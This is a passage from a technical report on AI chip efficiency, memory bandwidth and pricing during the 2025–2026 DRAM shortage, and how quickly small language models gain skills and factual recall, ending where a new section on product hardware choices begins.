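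The 2025 edition also rates the efficiency of graphics processors as medium, that of processors built around large matrix circuits as high, and that of chips built for a single application as very high. Changing the program takes seconds or minutes on a graphics processor and months on a single-application chip. A product maker could therefore get a one-time gain in efficiency by choosing a more specialized chip, but would find it harder to adopt a new kind of network later.

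### Improvement at constant power

The ranges below are estimates of how much faster new chips will get each year at the same power and number format, without sparsity. They are judgments based on the evidence above, not statistical intervals.

| Class of device | Growth per year | Over five years | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center chips | 15–40% | ×2.0–5.4 | Several studies of many chips |
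| Modules for robots and cars | 15–25% | ×2.0–3.1 | Three generations from one company |
| Phone NPUs | 15–35% | ×2.0–4.5 | One company's ratings, with no power figures |
| Microcontrollers and sensor chips | 5–30% | ×1.3–3.7 | A few energy tests |

For data-center chips, the upper end of the range is the long-run rate for leading chips and TPUs. The lower end allows for a slowdown like the one between the H100 and the B300, although the improvement between those two chips was even slower than the lower end. The range for robot modules is narrower because Nvidia's modules improved at similar rates from one generation to the next, but another company's chips might fall outside it. For microcontrollers, the lower end is based on Syntiant's specialized chips, whose efficiency rose about 6% a year. ST's general-purpose chips improved faster.

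These ranges cover arithmetic only, not memory bandwidth. A product that moves from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could double its speed once more, which would add an extra 15% a year over five years.

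## How fast memory improves, and what it costs

The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's robot modules doubled between 2018 and 2025, rising about 10% a year, while their arithmetic speed at a fixed number format rose 49% a year. Data-center chips have gained bandwidth much faster since 2022 because they can use an expensive kind of memory and have enough power to run it. Memory usually gets cheaper over time, but the average price of DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose about 4.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

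### The energy and time to read a number

A number in a separate memory chip has to travel about a centimeter to reach the processor, thousands of times as far as a number already beside the arithmetic circuits. Sending a bit along a wire takes an energy of

E = ½ × C × V²

where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it takes up per volt. Capacitance grows with length, and long wires also need extra circuits to keep the signal clear, so the energy rises at least in proportion to distance.

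*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) collects energy measurements from earlier studies. The arithmetic figures are for chips made with a 7-nanometer process. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Step | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| One 32-bit integer operation | 0.03 |
| One 32-bit floating-point operation | 1.31 |
| Reading 64 bits from the stacked memory of data-center chips | 250–450 |
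| Reading 64 bits from graphics-card memory (GDDR6) | 350–480 |
| Reading 64 bits from ordinary PC and server memory (DDR) | About 1,300 |

Lee and Bruck conclude that a DDR read takes 992 times as much energy as a floating-point operation. That read fetches 64 bits, enough for two 32-bit numbers, so the ratio per number is about 500 for DDR and 95 to 170 for stacked memory. The gap widened between the 45-nanometer and 7-nanometer processes, as the energy of a floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules while that of a DDR read stayed the same.

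On a phone, a model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each reads 1.5 GB for every token. A rough comparison in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) puts phone memory at about 17 GB per joule. At that rate, the reading takes about 0.09 joules per token. The model's 6 billion operations per token would take only 0.008 joules at 32-bit precision, and phones normally use 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less energy.

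Reading from memory also takes longer than calculating. Ma and Patterson give a delay of 10 to 100 nanoseconds for DRAM. In 50 nanoseconds, a phone NPU that does 16 trillion operations per second could do 800,000 of them. The processor uses a language model's weights in a known order, so it can request them in advance and avoid waiting for most of this delay, but this doesn't make up for a lack of bandwidth.

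### On-chip, low-power and stacked memory

On-chip memory, or SRAM, is part of the processor. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) reports that, in a 45-nanometer process, reading a 16-bit number takes 8 to 11 picojoules from SRAM and 640 from DRAM. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM, so a processor has room for little of it. Cerebras and Groq tried to build AI chips that used only SRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew those chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

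Phones, cars and robots mostly use LPDDR, a low-power form of DRAM in separate chips near the processor. Data-center accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks up to 16 layers of DRAM inside the processor's package. HBM has higher bandwidth because it has more data connections. An LPDDR5 module has 64 and an HBM4 stack has 2,048, so at the same speed per connection the stack delivers 32 times as much data.

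| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power | Bandwidth per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 17 GB/s |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 4 GB/s |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 41 GB/s |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 50 W | 0.1 GB/s |

These are Ma and Patterson's approximate figures. HBM moves the most data per watt, but a single stack draws several times as much power as a whole phone, and Ma and Patterson consider it infeasible for mobile devices. Power also limits LPDDR. At 17 GB/s per watt, a current flagship phone needs about 5 watts to reach its 85 GB/s, which is at least half of what a phone can use. Phone makers therefore can't raise bandwidth much faster than the memory's efficiency improves.

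### Growth in capacity and bandwidth

In 2023, Epoch AI found that the memory capacity of AI accelerators was doubling about every 4 years and their bandwidth every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson describe a similar gap but faster growth in both speed and bandwidth, with the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rising 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI's sample also included desktop cards, which don't use high-bandwidth memory, and this probably explains part of the slower growth it found.

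Bandwidth has since grown faster. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 GB of memory and reads 3,350 GB/s. Its Rubin chip, which began to reach cloud companies in late 2026, has 288 GB and reads 19,200 GB/s. Rubin has eight HBM stacks, compared with five on the H100, and each Rubin stack is about 3.6 times as fast.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of AI accelerators | Up to 2023 | 19% | Epoch AI |
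| Bandwidth of AI accelerators | Up to 2023 | 18% | Epoch AI |
| Bandwidth of Nvidia chips | 2012–2022 | 33% | Ma and Patterson |
| Bandwidth of one HBM stack | 2013–2026 | 24% | Ma and Patterson |
| Capacity, H100 to Rubin | 2022–2026 | 38% | Two chips |
| Bandwidth, H100 to Rubin | 2022–2026 | 55% | Two chips |
| Bandwidth, AGX Xavier to Thor | 2018–2025 | 10% | Two modules |

Nvidia cut Rubin's advertised memory bandwidth from 22,000 to 19,200 GB/s but left the advertised arithmetic speed unchanged, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Amir (2026) reported in October, in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, that the company had quietly changed the specifications. At the original figure, bandwidth would have grown 60% a year since the H100.

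In data-center chips, memory bandwidth now roughly keeps pace with arithmetic speed at a fixed number format. From the H100 to the B300 of 2025, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and 16-bit speed 2.3-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the combined bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing 4.1× a year and their combined computing power 3.4×. Bandwidth still falls behind when a model uses the B300's 4-bit arithmetic, which is about six times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic.

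#### Robot modules

Memory bandwidth doubled from 136.5 GB/s in Nvidia's AGX Xavier module of 2018 to 273 GB/s in its Thor module of 2025, or about 10% a year. Dividing bandwidth by the size of a model's weights gives the maximum tokens per second for a single user. The last column uses about 440 GB/s, which bandwidth would reach if it kept growing 10% a year for five more years.

| Dense model at 4 bits | Weights | Xavier (2018) | Thor (2025) | A module in 2030 |
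|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 91 | 182 | 293 |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 34 | 68 | 110 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 9 | 17 | 27 |

A robot maker who wants to keep the same speed can therefore increase active parameters by only about 60% in five years. The modules' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth. For each byte read from memory, Xavier can do about 230 operations on 8-bit numbers, and Thor can do about 1,900. A language model with 4-bit weights needs only four operations per byte when generating text for one user.

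### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, a measure of chips that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Jason Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how many tokens each kind of chip could produce on a fixed set of tasks and expresses the result relative to Nvidia's GB300.

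On work by AI agents, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Memory can explain much of that difference. Consider Kimi K2.6, whose weights take about 500 GB at 4 bits, with agents that each need 5 GB for their cache of earlier text:

1. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. After loading the weights they have 140 GB left, enough for 28 agents, or 3.5 per chip.
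2. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 GB. After loading the weights it has room for about 4,000 agents, or 56 per chip.
3. To write one token for every agent, the chips read the weights once and all the caches. At full bandwidth, this takes about 24 milliseconds on the H100s and 36 on the GB300s.
4. The H100s therefore write about 150 tokens per second per chip and the GB300s about 1,560, or 11 times as many.

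This example leaves out arithmetic and communication. In Epoch AI's index, capacity per chip depends heavily on the size of the group. GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same silicon.

To estimate the world's total capacity, Epoch AI combines the index with its data on chip sales:

total inference capacity = sum over all chip types of (number of chips × index score)

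Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total inference capacity rose 4.6-fold while total 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. Inference capacity grew faster because newer chips have more of it per unit of computing power. In a hypothetical stock of only H100s and GB300s, for example, a GB300 has 25 ÷ 2.5 = 10 times as much inference capacity per unit of computing power as an H100.

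| | Computing power in H100s | Computing power in GB300s | Total computing power | Total inference capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62 | 38 | 100 | 62 + 380 = 442 |
| One year later | 62 | 198 | 260 | 62 + 1,980 = 2,042 |
| Growth | ×1 | ×5.2 | ×2.6 | ×4.6 |

The real stock of chips includes many more types. Once most chips are of the newer kind, growth will slow toward the growth rate of computing power, unless the next generation brings a similar jump. The estimate also depends on the tasks, because short conversations need less memory and should give the newer chips a smaller advantage.

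A system that handles many requests at once can still answer each one slowly. In MLCommons results from November, a Vera Rubin system handling 1,536 simultaneous requests generated 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 per request. With five requests, each got 161 tokens per second. For a single user, the maximum speed on a GB300 is 2.4 times that on an H100, which is the ratio of their memory bandwidths. The 25-fold gain comes largely from serving many users together, so new chips are unlikely to bring a similar gain to phones and robots.

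Cheaper storage can replace some of the missing memory. The companies WEKA and Nebius ran 512 coding-agent sessions on eight B300s. When the system kept old caches on shared flash drives, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens as when it used only HBM. Without the drives, the system spent 60% of its prompt-reading work on text it had already processed. WEKA sells data storage, so it has an interest in this result.

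### Moving memory closer

Several designs are meant to shorten the distance data travels or make cheaper memory faster. Ma and Patterson favor high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips in the same way as HBM. One stack would hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and read at the same speed. But flash wears out with frequent writes, and each read takes microseconds to start. It would suit a model's weights but not the cache, which changes with every token.

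Another approach puts small processors inside the memory chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. They consider it a poor fit for data centers, because software would have to split a large model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB. It could work better on phones, which run smaller models for a single user. The company UPMEM reported a 20-fold gain in efficiency from such memory, but Lee and Bruck note that an independent evaluation found it cut energy use by 11% to 20% on some database operations and raised it by 58% on others.

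### Prices before the shortage

HBM was becoming more expensive before the general shortage. Its price per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, according to Ma and Patterson, and so did its price per unit of bandwidth. Taller stacks and denser chips are harder to make and package. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, limited capacity to package HBM with processors has repeatedly held back accelerator production.

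Ordinary memory, by contrast, became cheaper. A gigabyte of DDR4, the standard PC memory of the late 2010s, cost 46% less in 2025 than in 2022, a fall of about 19% a year. Prices may fall more slowly in future, because DRAM makers have found it harder to fit more bits on a chip. They used to quadruple a chip's capacity every three to six years, but quadrupling the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten. Flash capacity still doubles every three years, which favors models that run on phones and keep most of their weights in flash.

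### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The shortage began with demand from AI data centers. Memory makers produce HBM, server memory and phone memory from the same kind of silicon wafers, so the wafers they use for data centers aren't available for other products. By mid-2026, the shortage had spread from HBM and premium DRAM to almost every kind of memory, according to Han's *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026) in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES.

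In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers' revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose by a factor of

4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

This average covers all types of DRAM. Part of the increase may come from a shift toward expensive types such as HBM, so the price of phone memory may have risen by a different amount.

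Prices were still rising at the end of the year, though more slowly. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices to rise another 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for flash in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). At 10–15% a quarter, prices would rise 46–75% in a year.

AI and cloud companies are signing three- to five-year agreements for memory, and these deals cover up to 70% of the major makers' capacity (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). In late October, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). That forecast probably refers to the supply left for other buyers, since such a large fall in total production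 would be hard to reconcile with the makers' growing commitments to data centers.

#### Phones and other small devices

Phone makers can raise prices, accept lower profits or install less memory. Chinese brands are already changing which models they sell, and an analyst at DIGITIMES expected their fourth-quarter shipments to fall more than 35% from a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge clouds peak season*). Shipments of phone processors were on course to fall nearly 20% in 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*).

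Higher memory prices slow the spread of larger models on phones. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model and Google's newest Android AI features both require 12 GB of memory, and each extra gigabyte now costs phone makers much more than in 2025. The same is true for small computers and robot modules, where memory can be a large part of the cost.

#### When it might end

Forecasts from the second half of 2026 mostly put the end of the memory shortage in 2028 or give no end date. Samsung, one of the largest memory makers, warned that the shortage could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*). Wang reports that prices should keep climbing through 2027, and Han's sources expect the supply gap to widen that year. Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early, so they may overstate how long it will last. Weak sales of phones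 and PCs could ease the shortage somewhat sooner.

Prices could stay high for years after the shortage ends. Suppose a product's memory cost $10 in 2025 and costs $45 now, in line with the average increase. If prices then fell 19% a year, as DDR4's did from 2022 to 2025, the same memory would still cost $16 after five years. Prices could also fall much faster if new factories opened just as demand weakened. Ma and Patterson expect the price of ordinary DRAM to resume its long-term decline and HBM to keep getting more expensive.

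### Older memory in long-lived products

A processor works only with the memory types it was designed for. DDR4 and DDR5, for example, use different voltages and connections, so a company switching from one to the other has to redesign the circuit board and often replace the processor. It then has to retest the product and, for cars or medical devices, repeat safety approvals. Many makers of industrial equipment therefore keep buying the same memory chips for a decade or more.

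Memory makers have little reason to keep producing an old type of memory when they can use the same factory space for one that earns more. Supply of the old type can then fall faster than demand, which raises its price. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, contract prices for 8-gigabit DDR4 chips rose, affecting networking gear and industrial devices (Han, 2026, *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*).

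Small manufacturers are especially exposed because they buy too few chips to negotiate multiyear agreements like those cloud companies sign. They can stock up on memory, but that ties up money and requires them to predict how many products they will build and repair. If the memory maker stops making a chip, a product that uses it may need a new circuit board even though its processor and neural network still work.

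## How fast capability moves into smaller models

Small language models gain skills quickly but have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts. In August 2025, models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests. But between 2023 and 2026, open-weight models of a given size did not get measurably better at recalling such facts.

### Ways to improve a model of fixed size

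Developers can train a small model on more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1× a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models used about 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times the ratio that the Chinchilla law recommends. Small models often use far more. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter, and a 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion, or about 520 per parameter.

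Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, listed in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), is an extreme case. If Alibaba trained it on the Qwen3 family's full dataset of about 36 trillion tokens, the run took

C ≈ 6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations, only 2.4 times as many as training Qwen3-0.6B, though GPT-3 has about 290 times as many parameters. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best use of Qwen3-0.6B's training compute would be a model with 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens. That model would need 55 times as much memory and computation per token as Qwen3-0.6B, too much for a phone.

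In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, one part of a model's error depends only on its parameter count, so training on more text can't fully make up for a smaller size. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-0.6B scored 6.5 on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 36.9. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also beat a 3.1-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, which scored 23.7.

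The growth in training text will be hard to sustain. At 3.1× a year, tokens per parameter would rise almost 290-fold in five years. A developer who now trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would then need nearly 3 quadrillion.

Distillation gives the small model more information per token. Ordinary training shows it only which token came next in the text, while distillation adds a larger teacher model's probabilities for other tokens that could have come next. For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 candidates at each position from a vocabulary of 262,000, weighted by the teacher's probabilities.

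The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D leaves out the teacher's computation. If the student has N parameters, a teacher ten times larger needs 20 × N operations per token for its forward pass, compared with 6 × N to train the student. A larger teacher doesn't always help. In one experiment with 300 billion training tokens, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion.

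Changes in training alone can produce large gains. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from April 2025 with a July update of the same size. The score rose from 58.0 to 69.6 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and from 41.7 to 62.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The update outscored the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on both tests.

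Better architectures mostly save memory and computation, as in phone models that share caches between layers. Quantization lets a larger model fit into the same memory, but phones have little left to gain from it because their models already use 2 to 4 bits per weight.

### Image networks from 2012 to 2019

Researchers first measured this kind of progress in image networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation it took to train newer designs to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. They trained each design until it reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct category was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of images, and counted the operations used.

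EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, from 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The compute required halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold reduction each year. Moore's law would have reduced the cost of compute 11-fold over the same seven years.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
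| AlexNet | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |
| GoogLeNet | ×11 | ×0.38 | ×4.3 |
| MobileNet | ×8.2 | ×1.35 | ×11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | ×4.5 | ×5.5 | ×25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ×22 | ×2.0 | ×44 |

Most of the 44-fold gain came from needing fewer passes through the training images, which doesn't make the finished network faster. EfficientNet-B0 still needs half as many operations per picture as AlexNet. ShuffleNet v2, designed for phones, saved less in training but needs 5.5 times fewer operations per picture than AlexNet, so it was the better choice for a camera that only had to match AlexNet's accuracy.

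The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and counting only those passes reduces the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also shrank the training adjustments on a smoother schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of two to four. They were unsure how far their rate applied to other tasks. Later estimates for language models are higher, at 2× to 6× a year.

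### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, measures progress by the number of parameters a language model needs instead of its training compute. It defines

capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to get the same test score. Xiao and colleagues estimated it as follows:

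1. They trained a series of small reference models of different sizes in the same way.
2. They fitted one curve for how the models' error on test questions falls with size and training text, and another for how the test score rises as the error falls.
3. For each model they wanted to assess, they used the curves to find the size of a reference model with the same score.
4. They divided that size by the model's actual size.

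A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model needs to match its score, divided by the model's own parameter count. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best small models of 2024 reached about 3.

Xiao and colleagues then fitted a line to the natural logarithm of the highest density reached by each date, using 29 open base models (models not later trained to follow instructions). The line rose by 0.0073 a day, so density doubled every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, the later journal version covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. That is growth of about 11× a year.

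Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth largely to more and better training text, noting that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence object that the law counts parameters rather than compute, so it could simply reflect developers spending more compute on small models. They also criticize the use of very small reference models.

Some of the measured growth in density may not be real progress. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models because the data used to teach models to follow instructions can resemble test questions. They acknowledge that many developers now add such data earlier in training. The line is also fitted to the highest density at each date, which favors models whose scores such data has raised.

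Compressing a large model did not usually raise its density. Of several models made by distilling larger ones, in some cases after removing less important parts, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. Xiao and colleagues suspect the others needed more training.

Density can't keep growing 11× a year for the life of a durable product. Over five years it would increase about 145,000-fold, and a model with 3 billion parameters would match a reference model with more than 400 trillion.

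### A test with obscure facts

Li tested whether the law applies to factual recall, using the same set of obscure questions that produced the size estimates for closed models. The test covers 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fits the equation

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

N is the number of parameters and β₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. Li found that β₁, the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters, was 0.149, so doubling a model's size adds 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, β₂ would be 4.5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points a month.

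The measured gain was 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below the prediction. The interval is also consistent with slow progress, since its upper end, about 4 points a year, would be equivalent to a 1.8-fold increase in size each year.

Li also compared published scores on standard tests at a fixed model size. The samples are small, except for Li's own questions, and most of the scores come from the developers.

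| Test | Content | Models | Gain in points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Performance improved fastest on tests that demand more reasoning. It was as flat on SimpleQA, the other purely factual test, as on Li's questions, so a flaw in one dataset is less likely to explain the result.

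That matters because Li's work was hasty. Li wrote in a comment on *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that AI agents had generated the original paper, code and dataset in about four days. Benjamin and Lawrence found serious problems with the size estimates but could not overturn the result on recall. They repeated the analysis of the original 96 models with adjustments for developer and model family, without reasoning variants and with different scoring. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero every time.

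Li says the test falsifies the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence think it shows only that the law doesn't apply to recall of rare facts, which it was never meant to cover, and they note that models of a given size have often improved dramatically on tests of skills. Their reading fits the evidence better. The law's exact rate is doubtful for other reasons, but the improvement in skills is real.

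### Skills, stored facts and retrieval

A skill such as arithmetic is a procedure that works on many inputs, so better training can teach a model to do it with fewer parameters. An obscure fact, however, has to be stored. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025, for example, takes about 9 bits. At the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that Li cites, the year alone would use the capacity of about two to five parameters.

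Quantization may also limit recall, since a weight stored in 2 bits can't hold more than 2 bits of information. Compressing a model to 2 bits per weight would erase some facts if the model already used its full capacity.

Recall may have stayed flat because developers chose training text that favors reasoning over obscure facts, not necessarily because small models have no capacity to store more. For a product designer, the effect is the same unless developers choose different text.

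Many tasks require few stored facts because the input contains the information they need. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) studies relation extraction, the task of identifying how people or things named in a text are related. Models with under 1 billion parameters that were tuned for this task rivaled frontier models that were not. A small model could also interpret a command to a robot or summarize a message without knowing much about the world.

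For other tasks, retrieval can supply the facts. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, so the model only has to read the answer. Li cites earlier research in which retrieval succeeded on little-known facts that models failed to recall. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a university assistant that answers policy questions using retrieval and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper finds such local models adequate but notes that larger ones reason better and have broader knowledge.

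Retrieval therefore closes much of the gap when the designer knows what users will ask about and can store the right documents. It helps less with open-ended questions, where the search may find nothing useful, or when the model must combine facts from several places. Reading 1,000 tokens of retrieved text also adds 1.5 seconds to each answer at the 656 tokens per second that Cai and colleagues measured on a 2024 phone.

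Keeping extra parameters in flash memory may also help, because factual recall depends more on how many parameters a model stores than on how many are active. Apple's 20-billion-parameter phone model may therefore recall more facts than a dense model that runs at the same speed.

### The lag on a single graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models that could run on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared the models on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, an Artificial Analysis index that combines several tests, and LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

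In Epoch AI's data, the lag varies by measure. For each measure, the table gives the first local model in the data to match or beat GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

| Measure | GPT-4o | First local model to match it | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 56 | 6.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 32 | 6.5 months |
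| MMLU-Pro | 74 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, January 2025 | 74 | 8 months |
| LMArena | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 1,363 | 10 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The table is consistent with this, since the longest lag is on the measure based on users' votes, but it covers only one frontier model. Quantization could add to the lag, because the largest local models in the comparison have 33 billion parameters, which take 66 GB at 16 bits, about twice the card's memory.

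Newer estimates cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they lagged behind frontier models by about 3 months on average. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of 4 months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag was longer for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (about 7 months) and for cybersecurity (6 to 7 months). Many of the best open models are now far too large for one card, so a buyer limited to a single card can expect a longer lag.

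*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared local models from different dates with the same 235-billion-parameter model, Qwen3. The best local models equaled or beat it on 28.0% of real user requests in April 2024 and 78.2% in August 2025. Part of that gain came from running larger models, as the memory of local computers grew from under 20 GB to more than 200 GB.

### The lag on phones

Evidence for phones is much thinner. Tunguz (2026) estimates in *Pocket Power* that models that run on phones caught up with GPT-4o after 23 months, when Google released Gemma 4 E4B in spring 2026. The estimate comes from an investor's blog and relies on a single benchmark, HumanEval, which tests short programming tasks.

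Tunguz also calculates that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o's score fell 450-fold. The phone model has about 4 billion parameters, so this implies 1.8 trillion for GPT-4o, which is the unofficial figure for the older GPT-4. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimates, the reduction would be about 50-fold.

The July 2025 update of Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 takes about 2 GB at 4 bits per weight, which a flagship phone can hold. Released 14 months after GPT-4o, it scored 62.0 on GPQA, well above GPT-4o's 49, but still trailed on MMLU-Pro, with 69.6 against 74. Alibaba ran its own tests, so the comparison with Epoch AI's figures is rough. Together with Tunguz's estimate, it suggests that skills reach flagship phones one to two years after they appear in frontier models.

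The lag comes mainly from the model's size, not from running it on a phone. *Nexus* (2026) ran the same tests on a phone and a server, and got 70 right answers on the phone and 73 on the server. The phone did slow down as it warmed up and as the text grew longer.

Cheaper phones are further behind. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an app that used Gemma 4 E2B on phones with at least 8 GB of memory and offered Qwen3-0.6B as a smaller alternative for phones with as little as 2 GB. The developers rejected E4B, the model in Tunguz's comparison, because it needed 12 GB.

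Models small enough to run on phones may not match GPT-4o's factual recall for many years. GPT-4o's score on Li's questions corresponds to about 390 billion stored parameters. By Li's fitted line, a typical model with 4 billion would score about 32 points lower. Even if models of that size improved by 4 points a year, the upper end of Li's interval, they would need about eight years to close the gap without retrieval.

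## Choosing hardware for a product that must last

A company picks the processor for a car or robot years before the first sale, and buyers keep the product for years afterward. A device with a 2026 chip may still be in use in 2039, when new chips will be about 6 to 80 times as energy-efficient, depending on how fast they improve. That gap does little harm if the device's job never changes, but it becomes expensive if the company has promised abilities that turn out to need a larger model, as Tesla did with about 4 million cars.

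### How long products last

Cars last about 13 years on average, according to Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026). Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert, told Axios that people discard phones and laptops after perhaps five years, while a car can have a dozen years or more left when its computer becomes obsolete. Makers of industrial equipment often keep buying the same memory chips for a decade or more, which suggests that their designs stay in production at least that long.

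Design time comes on top of service life. By April 2026, Tesla had finished designing its AI5 chip and sent it for manufacture. In July, the company hoped to reach volume production in mid-2027 or later that year. The chip would therefore take more than a year to go from finished design to volume production, and the product around it needs its own testing.

Even a phone can quickly become outdated. The standard iPhone 17 has too little memory for the 20-billion-parameter model that Apple announced less than a year after the phone went on sale.

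### The mismatch in 2018

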